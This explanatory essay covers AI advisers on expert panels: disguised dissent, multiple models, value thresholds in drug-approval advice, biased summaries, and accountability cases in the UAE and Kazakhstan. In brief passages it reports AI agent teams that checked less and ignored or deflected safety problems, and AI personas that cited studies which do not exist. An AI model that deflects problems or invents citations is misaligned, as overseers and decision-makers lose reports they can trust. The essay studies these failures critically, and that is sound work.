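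Neither version gave juniors much power, and about 80% of final decisions across the experiment followed the seniors' preference. The exact scores are uncertain because each AI condition had only 12 juniors. People assigned an opinion may also care less about it than an expert who has spent years forming one. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether any version improved the decisions.

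### Why disguise can cost the dissenter her objection

Disguising a junior's objection as the AI's works only if it looks like one of the AI's routine objections, but this also gives seniors a reason to dismiss it. One senior told Lee and colleagues, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only the junior knew that the group had ignored a person, and she risked revealing that the objection was hers if she defended it too eagerly.

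A junior who raised an objection through the AI lost control over how and when it appeared. Juniors complained that the AI made their points sound too formal and that they had to wait for its turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. Managing a private conversation alongside the public one was tiring. One junior wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

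Asch's findings suggest another explanation. An AI that objects independently can act as an ally. A junior in the same team's earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, said the AI made her feel less isolated. But a junior who recognises her own argument in the AI's message knows she is still alone. Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, which made it seem contrarian. Asch's subjects lost most of their independence when an ally changed sides, so an AI objector should perhaps keep its position until new evidence counts against it.

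The relay also hides from the seniors that a colleague read the evidence and disagreed. They might reconsider if they knew this, but they see only an AI objecting, as AIs in such meetings do, so a sincere objection looks to them like an assigned one.

A safer relay would tell the panel that a message came from a member without saying which one. Lee and colleagues also suggest letting the sender edit and approve the wording and choose when it appears. These changes would restore some of the objection's weight but give a specialist little anonymity, since everyone on the drug panel would guess who had written three paragraphs about liver enzymes.

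The secretary can make the dissenter harder to identify by collecting a written objection from every member before the meeting. Each member would mark privately whether they hold the objection or only think the panel should consider it. The secretary could then report that at least one member holds the liver objection, and colleagues couldn't identify the dissenter just because she submitted an objection. They might still recognise her expertise, so the secretary should not promise her complete anonymity.

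### Dissent among several AI advisers

A panel can also show its members the answers of several models, so that they see any disagreement between the models directly. In the main study by Tsuchiya and Baba, 260 online workers in Japan predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases, first alone and then with one, three or five AI advisers.

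People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on the income task (73.7% versus 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% versus 64%), but there was no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Each adviser was 70% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But the advisers were decision trees (sets of simple rules) fitted to the same 500 examples, so they probably shared some errors. Participants also didn't always follow the majority.

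How much participants followed the advice depended strongly on whether the advisers agreed. The table covers cases with three advisers in which the participant initially disagreed with the majority.

| Task | Followed a wrong majority, 3–0 | Followed a wrong majority, 2–1 | Followed a right majority, 3–0 | Followed a right majority, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
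| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting adviser roughly halved the rate at which people gave up a correct answer. But it also made them much less likely to accept a correction when they were wrong. Let a be the share of these disagreements in which the majority is right. On the reoffending task, the dissenter prevents 33 percentage points of bad switches and 23 points of good ones, so it improves accuracy if

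33(1 − a) > 23a

which means that a must be below 0.59. The corresponding limits are 0.47 for income and 0.60 for dating. If unanimous advice is usually right, adding an artificial dissenter would do more harm than good.

This calculation assumes that the dissenter caused the whole difference. But the advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's study split on their own, probably more often on difficult cases, and were not assigned to dissent at random. People also have good reason to trust a split vote less. With five advisers, a single dissenter clearly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks but not on the income task. When the advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

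A drug panel would differ from the experiment in having expert members and in the kind of model that advises them. In the experiment, decision trees made the predictions and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. A panel would probably consult large language models, which often make the same errors, so members could give too much weight to the models' agreement. The secretary should show where the models' reasons differ and avoid presenting five nearly identical models as five independent votes.

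### Choosing a design by what it protects

These designs solve different problems, so the right one may depend on whether a panel wants to protect a person who objects or to hear more arguments.

| Design | What it can protect | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI that argues against the group | Variety of arguments | The human dissenter, whom the group can still outvote without answering |
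| AI that presents a member's objection as its own | The dissenter's identity | Her influence and her ability to defend the point |
| Several AI advisers with separate answers | Accuracy, if they make different mistakes | Knowledge that none of the models has |
| Named human dissenter | A sincere objection that someone can defend | The dissenter's standing with colleagues |

For the drug panel, an AI critic would be most useful before the meeting, when it could list possible weaknesses in the trial. Members could check each item against the file and delete the ones that don't apply. During the meeting, it should intervene only when the group is agreeing quickly or is about to vote. A question such as "Which of the trials followed patients for more than six months?" is better than a general warning about safety because it gives members something to look up.

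### Signs that the objections have become a ritual

An AI can produce objections indefinitely, so their number is a poor measure of dissent. The secretary should look instead at how the panel answers them. If the minutes answer every objection with "the panel noted this point", members have probably stopped examining them. A substantive answer changes the recommendation, gives the evidence that settles the question, or records that the question remains open. Lee and colleagues suggest having each member reply briefly or update a rating before the group moves on, but this can become routine too.

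Another warning sign is when members answer a colleague's objection with "the AI already raised that". The specialist may have added her own experience of patients with similar enzyme rises, but her colleagues treat her point as a repeat of the AI's. Members may also stay silent because they assume the AI will object for them, which comparing the private ballot with the discussion would reveal. If three members privately want to wait but only the AI argues for waiting, the AI is replacing human dissent.

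A regulator could test whether people discount objections from a machine by giving groups of volunteers old cases in which a sound objection changed the decision. Half of the groups would see the objection under a colleague's name, and the other half would see the same words under an AI label. If the groups shown the AI label checked the evidence much less often, the regulator should not let an AI present members' objections as its own.

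### When to appoint a named human dissenter

If the sealed judgments show that a member disagrees and she is willing to speak, the chair should give her time to present her case, and introduce it as her own view rather than as an exercise. Hearing from her directly matters most when the objection rests on clinical experience, unpublished evidence or a value choice, because colleagues will need to question her. If another member shares even part of her view, the chair should ask that person to speak too.

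The panel should judge a dissenter's success by more than whether she wins the vote. Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. But a dissenter who loses the vote may still get the panel to recommend monthly blood tests or a review after twelve months. If she changes her mind during the discussion, she should explain which evidence persuaded her. Otherwise, members who quietly agreed with her may give in, as Asch's subjects did when their ally joined the majority. A simultaneous vote also reduces that risk.

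When nobody on the panel disagrees, the panel can invite an outside expert who actually holds the opposite view. If it can't find one, it can borrow a practice that Nemeth described to Schlitz. After deciding to buy a stock, the investment firm Finchwood Capital has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to real dissent as a group without a dissenter can get. An AI could help find evidence for such a memo, but a member of the panel should write the argument and defend it.

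Having the AI present a member's objection as its own makes sense mainly when speaking openly could get her fired or lead to serious retaliation. Even then, the member should make that choice herself, knowing that her colleagues may ignore an objection they think came from the AI.

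## Separating value choices from findings and reporting disagreement

A dissenter who is outvoted depends on the report to convey her reasons to the decision-maker. The drafter can leave those reasons out, or can present the majority's priorities as facts, which makes her objection look like a mistake about the evidence. To avoid the second problem, the panel has to know which of its choices the evidence couldn't settle.

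### Where value choices enter

Some value choices come from how the question is worded. "Is the drug safe enough to approve?" implies that approval needs justifying, while "Should patients wait another six months for it?" implies that delay does. Others come from which outcomes the panel counts. If members compare only hospital stays and liver injuries, they have either decided that tiredness, price and the burden on families don't matter or never considered them.

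The panel also has to decide how much weight to give each group of patients. Suppose severe liver injury affects one patient in 1,000 overall, but nine in 1,000 among the tenth of patients who already have liver disease. The rate among everyone else is then about one in 9,000, and patients with liver disease suffer 90% of the injuries. Whether that is acceptable for the sake of the other patients is a value choice, and a panel that reports only the average makes that choice without disclosing it.

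"The trial found no sign of serious liver damage" and "the trial was too short to detect serious liver damage" can describe the same six months of data. Factual and value judgments never separate completely, because how much evidence a careful person wants before writing "no sign" depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. But an estimate with a range leaves more of that choice to the regulator than the word "safe" does.

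The threshold for action, or how likely a harm must be to justify preventing it, is the value choice that most often decides the advice.

### The same probability, opposite advice

Suppose two experts agree that a harm has a probability of 0.15. Acting costs C whether or not the harm would have happened, and it prevents a loss of L if it would have. Without action, the expected loss is the probability p times L, so acting is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or

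p > C/L

The first expert thinks the loss is ten times as bad as the cost of acting, so her threshold is 0.10 and she advises acting. The second thinks it is five times as bad, so his threshold is 0.20 and he advises against acting. Better data will settle their dispute only if the estimate drops below 0.10 or rises above 0.20.

A model that returns only the word "act" also relies on a ratio of loss to cost, but readers can't see it. If the model puts the probability of the loss at 0.15, its advice implies that the loss is more than 6.7 times as bad as the cost of acting. A reader who thinks the loss is only five times as bad can't tell that the advice rests on a different value judgment from hers.

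Agreement can be just as misleading, because experts can give the same advice for different reasons. An expert who puts the probability at 0.05 and the loss at 30 times the cost of acting will advise acting, and so will one who puts the probability at 0.30 and the loss at five times the cost. If new evidence showed that the probability was 0.10, the first would still advise acting but the second would not.

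The formula assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If acting works only half the time, the thresholds double, and the first expert changes sides.

On the drug panel, the action is to wait for the twelve-month data. Suppose that, among 10,000 patients, waiting would lead to 400 hospital stays that the drug would have prevented. Waiting would spare ten people a severe injury by the liver specialist's estimate of one per 1,000 patients, and one person by the model's estimate of one per 10,000.

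| One severe liver injury is as bad as | Advice if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Advice if the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hospital stays | Approve | Approve |
| 100 hospital stays | Approve | Wait |
| 500 hospital stays | Wait | Wait |

The tenfold dispute about the injury rate changes the advice only for someone who equates a severe injury with between 40 and 400 hospital stays. Anyone outside that range can stop arguing about the rate. (The table leaves out one benefit of waiting, which is that the longer data would also protect later patients.)

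Few experts would be comfortable saying how many hospital stays are as bad as one liver injury. It is easier to ask them what injury rate would change their advice. If the specialist would switch to approving the drug at one injury in 4,000 patients, she treats one injury as about as bad as 160 hospital stays.

### Finding the ratio behind a model's recommendation

The secretary can test a model in the same way, by changing only the injury rate in copies of the file. If the model recommends approval at one in 2,000 and waiting at one in 500, its recommendations equate one injury with somewhere between 20 and 80 hospital stays. The secretary should repeat the test with different wording, in case the phrasing affects the answer. Asking the model to describe its values is less reliable, because a model's choices can contradict its stated values.

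Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, inferred values from choices on a larger scale. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two reasonable options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. They tagged each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral (0) towards four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. The difference between the two options on each principle, Δ, went into the equation

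log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

The fitted weights, w, show which principles a decision-maker prioritizes. Someone who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, however badly it does on the other principles, gets a high weight for respecting those wishes.

Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 physicians answered each once. The physicians typically split about 18 to 7. Eleven of the twelve models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no more likely to vary their recommendations where the physicians were divided. Their answers often acknowledged values on both sides, so a reader would see a balanced discussion even when the recommendation never changed.

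Most models' priorities were within the range of the individual physicians', which suggests that a model is more like one doctor with firm views than a panel. A single physician might be just as consistent if asked ten times. A secretary who runs one model 20 times will learn how firm its recommendation is, but not how divided experts are. The weights are uncertain, since physicians who retagged the cases agreed with one another on only 59% of the tags, but the finding about consistency doesn't depend on the weights.

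A model may acknowledge what matters to the people affected without changing its advice as much as that acknowledgment implies. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two patient cases, with and without a statement of what the patient wanted. Without the statement, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations at 3.5 on a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive), while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2. When the patient stated a preference, all four models always acknowledged it, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average.

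This was a small pilot with one run per condition, and some preferences may not justify a large change in treatment. Basu presents the results as a first step towards "Values In the Model" labels, which a medical symposium had proposed, modelled on nutrition labels. A general label could mislead a panel because a model's score can vary by case. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on the heart case and 3 on the cancer case, so a panel on heart failure would have to test the model on heart failure.

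### How a risk score changes the weighing

A model can affect a value choice without recommending anything. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 people recruited online to act as officials. Some considered whether to release or detain criminal defendants before trial, and others considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Half of the participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, or that the loan applicant wouldn't repay.

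A score like this can change decisions by changing people's estimates of the risk or how much weight they give it. To separate the two effects, Green and Chen needed to know how risky each case seemed to the people deciding it. Asking them would have drawn their attention to risk, so a quarter of the participants only estimated risks and the rest only made decisions. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each case, with or without the score, as a proxy for the risk that the deciders perceived.

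In the loan task, the score lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Rejections hardly changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it) because people also became less willing to accept risk. In a simulation where the score changed only the estimates, rejections fell to 14.9%. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection from someone without the score and an 18.8% chance from someone with it. Based on the published coefficients, the perceived risk at which a typical participant was as likely to reject as to approve fell from about 69% to 52%. Participants acted as though an unpaid loan had become worse compared with refusing a family money for repairs.

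In the court task, the equivalent threshold stayed at about 45%, but decisions followed perceived risk more closely. Participants with the score detained fewer low-risk defendants and more high-risk ones. In the simulations, this change in how participants weighed risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

The scores made people's estimates more accurate in both tasks, so they would have counted as a success if judged on accuracy alone. Participants also didn't seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

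These were lay people making quick decisions, and the perceived risks were group averages. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which a risk score changed the sentences that 340 judges gave in a simulation, so professionals can be affected too, but the experiment couldn't show whether the judges' estimates or their priorities had changed. A panel can check this if each member's sealed judgment includes the injury rate at which she would change her advice. If those rates shift after members see the model's estimate, the estimate has affected their values as well as their view of the facts. The secretary could also present the model's risk figure next to the number of hospital stays the drug would prevent.

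### Simulated experts agree too much

A convenor who worries that the panel's values are too narrow might ask a model to simulate experts with other outlooks. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested this by simulating 277 professional philosophers who had published their views on up to 100 questions. They gave seven models each philosopher's career profile, including university, doctorate and specialisms, and had the models answer as that person. They coded the answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

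The philosophers' answers to a question varied more (average variance 0.062) than the models' simulations of them (0.026 to 0.043). The models also exaggerated how much specialists in a field agree. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reasoning. In the simulations, the difference averaged 69 points. The models' errors were larger in applied ethics than in the philosophy of science, and largest in the philosophy of religion. A panel that simulated ten liver specialists might similarly get the same stereotyped view from all ten and understate how much real specialists disagree.

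Some of the lost variety probably comes from the models' settings. Shi and Haupt had each model return its most likely answer, so if 60% of people with a certain background hold a view, the model may attribute it to all of them. More randomness might help, but Chandak and colleagues allowed for random variation and their models still rarely changed their recommendations. The comparison is also uneven because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, presumably those that interested them, while the models answered between 36% and 70%. Still, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports the same weakness in simulated opinion surveys, which reproduced average opinions moderately well but understated how much people differ.

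Simulated experts, like other AI personas, are more useful for finding arguments than for counting votes. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a program in which AI personas with different moral outlooks debate a policy and then vote in secret. In the test case, six personas chose between four rules for allocating an English health service's 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Zohny then replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser, and ran the debate again.

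| Rule | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess patients and move ventilators to those likelier to survive | 2 | 0 |
| Rank patients by prognosis and break ties with a weighted lottery | 4 | 4 |
| Allocate once and never take a ventilator away for someone else | 0 | 2 |
| Same as the first rule, with extra points for essential workers | 0 | 0 |

Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. In the first debate, the minority wanted doctors to be able to move ventilators between patients, while in the second it wanted a stricter promise never to do so. A minister who read only the vote count wouldn't know what compromise to offer the minority.

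The consequentialist persona judges policies by their results, so its recommendation depended on which results it counted. It first backed moving ventilators because this would save an estimated six to nine more lives. In the second debate, it also counted lawsuits, trauma among staff and lost public trust, and switched to the lottery.

These estimates are not evidence about real hospitals. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* warns that the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist. Zohny also held only one debate with each panel, and the answers were partly random, so some votes might have changed even with the same six members. Every persona also ran on the same model. A panel therefore shouldn't tell a regulator that four out of six simulated ethicists agree.

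### What summaries do to minority positions

Even if the panel has recorded every view accurately, an AI draft may represent some views better than others. The largest test of this is DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*. It contains 3,000 opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. Five models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it.

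The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models against the contributors' opinions, from 0 to 1.

The gap in representation between self-described minorities and everyone else was up to 0.08 on tariffs (about 0.6 points on the original five-point scale) and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. Opinions that software identified as having unusual content scored 0.036 lower on average across all ten questions. Randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the gap. An opinion's position in the input didn't seem to matter either, so shuffling the experts' statements probably wouldn't help.

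Of everyone who either felt they were in the minority or held an uncommon view, fewer than one in ten fit both descriptions. One person who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data felt alone, though that view was common. Another held the uncommon view that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, but didn't think of it as a minority view.

A panel that asks only who dissents will miss members who vote with the majority for different reasons. Suppose a pharmacologist votes with the majority to approve a heart drug, but only because she assumes patients will take it in hospital, where staff check their enzymes every week. If the regulator allows it at home, she no longer has that reason to approve it. A draft that lists nine votes in favour and one shared rationale would leave out the condition on her vote.

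The measured gaps are modest, and the automated judge's scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. General-purpose models were worse judges, with correlations no higher than 0.4, which is another reason to have people check how a draft states an objection. The setting also differs from a panel's, because a summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out most of the detail, while a report on ten experts has room for all their reasons.

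### A format for the report

A panel can keep findings, values and dissent apart with a report in three parts and a check before publication.

1. *Findings with ranges.* The report gives each estimate with the lowest and highest figures from members, the evidence behind each end, and the model's figure on a separate line. It also says how sure members were individually, because ten confident experts who disagree are in a different position from ten who all admit they don't know.

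2. *Value premises as conditions.* The report states any premise that could change the advice in an "if" sentence, including premises about who bears the harm. The panel may say which premise it prefers, as long as it labels this as a preference.

3. *Dissents in their authors' words.* Each dissenter writes her own statement or approves one that somebody else has drafted. It appears straight after the recommendation.

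4. *A check against the sealed judgments.* The secretary compares the draft with what members wrote before and after they saw the model's view, and corrects the draft before it leaves the panel.

On the drug panel, the first three parts could fit on one page.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | Members put the rate of severe liver injury between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000. The model's estimate was 1 in 10,000. No trial of this or related drugs lasted more than six months. |
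| Condition | If one severe injury is as bad as fewer than 40 hospital stays, approve now. If it is as bad as more than 800, wait. In between, the advice depends on the injury rate. |
| Dissent | "I would wait for the twelve-month data. Six months is too short to tell whether raised enzymes lead to liver failure, and none of the related trials ran for longer." |

The upper limit in the condition is 800 because the lowest estimate in this example is one in 20,000, half the model's rate.

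Dissenters need to approve the text because a drafter can mention a concern without conveying it. "The panel noted the importance of liver safety" acknowledges the specialist's value but has as little effect as when Basu's models acknowledged their patients' values. *Habermolt* (2026) offers a partial precedent, a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of users, who can inspect and correct the output at any time. On a panel, dissenters need to make corrections before publication, since corrections do little good once the minister has read the report. Silence shouldn't count as approval, and dissenters who prefer not to be named can approve a statement that doesn't name them.

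The secretary shouldn't merge two dissents just because they recommend the same thing. In ADEPT's first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist both wanted to move ventilators between patients, but the nurse wanted a longer trial of treatment first. Members of the majority who have their own reasons, like the pharmacologist, should also be able to add a sentence.

The secretary has to check the draft for both omissions and unsupported additions. The secretary first lists every reason in the sealed and revised judgments and marks where the draft includes it. Any missing reason goes back to the member who gave it, who decides whether it still matters. The secretary then looks for the judgment or document that supports each sentence of the draft. If a sentence such as "the benefits clearly outweigh the risks" came from the model and not from any member, it must be removed unless a member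 adopts it and states the premise.

As a last test, a colleague who hasn't seen the judgments reads the draft and writes down what the dissenter wants and why. The dissenter then checks the answer. If the colleague has misstated her position, for example by writing that she wants closer monitoring after approval, the draft has failed, even if it refers to her politely.

### When the decision-maker wants one answer

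A panel can state the premise its recommendation depends on and still give the clear answer that ministers and chief executives often ask for. "Nine of ten members advise approval now, unless you regard one severe liver injury as worse than 400 hospital stays" is a clear answer for a regulator who doesn't hold that view. If the next sentence gives the specialist's figure of 40, the regulator also knows what the disagreement is about. A list of conditions can look evasive, and it is evasive if the panel uses it to avoid saying what it thinks the facts are.

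The panel can leave out many conditions. If its advice is the same at every ratio a reasonable person might choose, it should say so in a sentence, which gives the regulator more reason to trust the advice than a recommendation alone would. The regulator can also supply the premise when it commissions the advice, perhaps based on the risks it accepted for similar drugs, so that the panel can give a single answer.

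A more serious worry is that a decision-maker will pick whichever premise supports what she already wanted to do. Asking her to state her premise before she sees the results reduces this risk. If she refuses, she at least has to choose one openly when she uses the report. If the report gave only a recommendation, she could follow or reject it without saying how many liver injuries she was prepared to accept.

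Conditional recommendations may be useless in an emergency, when a doctor with one free ventilator and two patients who need it needs a rule. The panel should therefore settle the value choices beforehand with whoever has the authority to make them, and write a rule that staff can apply under pressure. The document explaining the rule should include the premises and dissents so that people reviewing it after the emergency can find them.

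## Fixing who answers for the advice

A report can record every dissent accurately and still leave nobody accountable for its errors. Suppose the regulator approves the heart drug, and a year later patients are admitted to hospital with liver failure. An inquiry asks who decided that the enzyme rises were "mild and reversible". The members say they relied on the model's summary, and the chair says he relied on the members. The regulator says it followed the panel, and adds that an AI analysis also supported approval. The model's supplier replies that it told customers in its terms of use to check the output.

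Blaming the model doesn't help, because it faces no consequences. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger for the chatbot's wrong advice. That ruling settles which organisation pays, but a panel also has to settle which person should have checked the advice.

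### Why ten readers may check less than one

People feel less obliged to act when somebody else could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that self-interest alone can produce it. Suppose that each of n members could check the model's summary against the file. Checking costs a member c in time and effort, and an error that nobody catches costs every member L, for example in reputation. If each member checks with probability p, the chance that none of a member's colleagues checks is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Members have no reason to check more or less often when the cost of checking equals the expected loss from leaving it to the others:

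c = L × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that nobody on the panel checks is then

(1 − p)ⁿ = (c/L)^(n/(n − 1))

If the burden of checking, c, is a tenth of the loss from a missed error, L, the chance that nobody checks is 1% on a panel of two and 7.7% on a panel of ten, where each member checks only 23% of the time. A person working alone would always check, because c is smaller than L and nobody else will do it, and naming one member of a panel as the checker puts her in the same position.

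*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found a similar problem in teams of only AI agents. On software and consulting tasks, teams could act less safely than a single agent, and much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. AI agents have no careers or friendships at stake, so this is only indirect evidence about human panels, but it casts doubt on the idea that a draft is safe because ten people have read it.

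### The nearest human takes the blame

A named lead can also become a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators thought the valve was closed, but cooling water kept escaping through it. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. The operators and pilots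 did make mistakes, but Elish argues that the public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid too little attention to the systems that had made them likely.

On the drug panel, the secretary is the most exposed to blame. She typed the prompt and circulated the summary, so her name is on both. But she didn't choose the model, she isn't a liver specialist, and she had only one afternoon. To avoid blaming her for what she couldn't control, the panel has to match responsibility with control. For example, whoever answers for the choice of model must have been able to choose a different one.

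### When human review is only a signature

Ben Green, who ran the loan and court experiments with Chen, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies legitimize faulty tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision.

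Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case. For a hybrid panel, this would mean testing the reviewers as well as the model before the panel starts work.

Human review can still catch wrong AI advice. People who had already made their own judgment rejected most of it in the datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues analysed, although the pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues studied gave way more under time pressure. Review seems worth having if the reviewer has enough time, the right information and the power to reject the advice.

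A panel can check each of these. At two minutes a page, the 400-page drug file takes more than 13 hours to read, so a member with one free evening can't vouch for a summary of all of it, though she could vouch for the liver tables. She also needs the original documents, the model's record on similar questions, and the authority to send a draft back without the chair's permission, even if the regulator is waiting.

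An outsider can count how often a reviewer refuses to approve a passage. If a model makes a significant error in one out of every 20 passages, about ten of 200 passages will contain one. A reviewer who approved all 200 unchanged either received unusually good drafts or wasn't reading them. Green's objection applies fully to a panel that has never counted its refusals.

### The UAE's cabinet adviser

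In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. It would analyse their decisions immediately and give technical advice, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. An official description, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, also calls it an advisory member and adds little else.

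On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved a more specific tool, the Cabinet AI Advisor. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad, make recommendations from an approved set of sources, and follow up on how ministries carry out decisions. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the AI adviser's help, to keep work going and speed it up. This system brings the AI closer to the decision itself, and the only safeguard the announcement mentions for it is "a governed framework".

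The AI's public role is therefore to analyse and recommend. The official announcements contain no rule on who approves its sources, whether ministers can see where the 32 advisers disagree, whether the minutes record recommendations the cabinet rejected, or who answers for a bad recommendation. They promise confidentiality, which is normal for cabinet papers but makes it hard for outsiders to check how these matters are handled. The UAE Cabinet's *قرار مجلس الوزراء رقم (40) لسنة 2024 بشأن حوكمة مجالس الإدارة* (2024), a resolution on federal boards, covers the board secretary, meetings, and members' neutrality and disclosure, but it predates the AI's seat.

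The clearest statements about responsibility come from experts, and they do not bind ministers. In 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), the AI expert Sami Abdulnour argues that people remain responsible for the final decision, as well as for verifying the inputs and balancing priorities. Sultan Al Raeesi, a policy specialist in a national programme for experts, says in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) that AI's growing role in policy needs clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability.

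Abdulnour also points out that the system saves time by running its analyses in parallel instead of passing a file from team to team. Those handovers were slow, but each one gave an official a chance to object under their own name. If the 32 advisers divide the work by subject, as the announcement suggests, a minister may also get only one assessment of the cost, with nothing to compare it with.

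### A board member that can't sign a ballot

Kazakhstan went further and gave an AI a vote on a company board. Samruk-Kazyna, the state holding company for much of the country's oil, rail and energy industry, added an AI board member called SKAI on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented it as a "digital independent member" that analyses the board's decisions since 2008, among other documents. Independent directors are supposed to bring an outside view, but a model that works from the board's past decisions may instead be good at predicting what the board would have done anyway.

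In the official account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75%, to 721 billion tenge. The accompanying figures show that the number of those producers had fallen from 516 to 497. The account doesn't give SKAI's votes or its reasons, although *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the fund's chief executive later said SKAI had "voted on all the items".

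Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors and forbids them to delegate their functions, the lawyer Yersain Ospanov explains in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). Samruk-Kazyna replied to a shareholders' association that, under the fund's own special law, the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov answers that this rule doesn't determine who is eligible to be a director. Kazakhstan's financial regulator also considers the AI's appointment unlawful, according to Birchall.

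The ban on delegation matters because someone has to upload the papers, configure the system and, when the board votes by post or email, sign the ballot. A court might treat SKAI's votes as those of whoever operated it. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by post or email, and that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. A director who voted against a decision or missed the meeting can challenge it if the board broke the rules, as can a shareholder whose rights the decision infringes. Ospanov advises investors to consider asking for written assurances of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because of SKAI's part in it.

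Official descriptions of SKAI have become more modest. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members but not as one of the four independent ones. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice from May, puts the board at "eight people", which matches the fund's list only if SKAI is counted. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for the national railway, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

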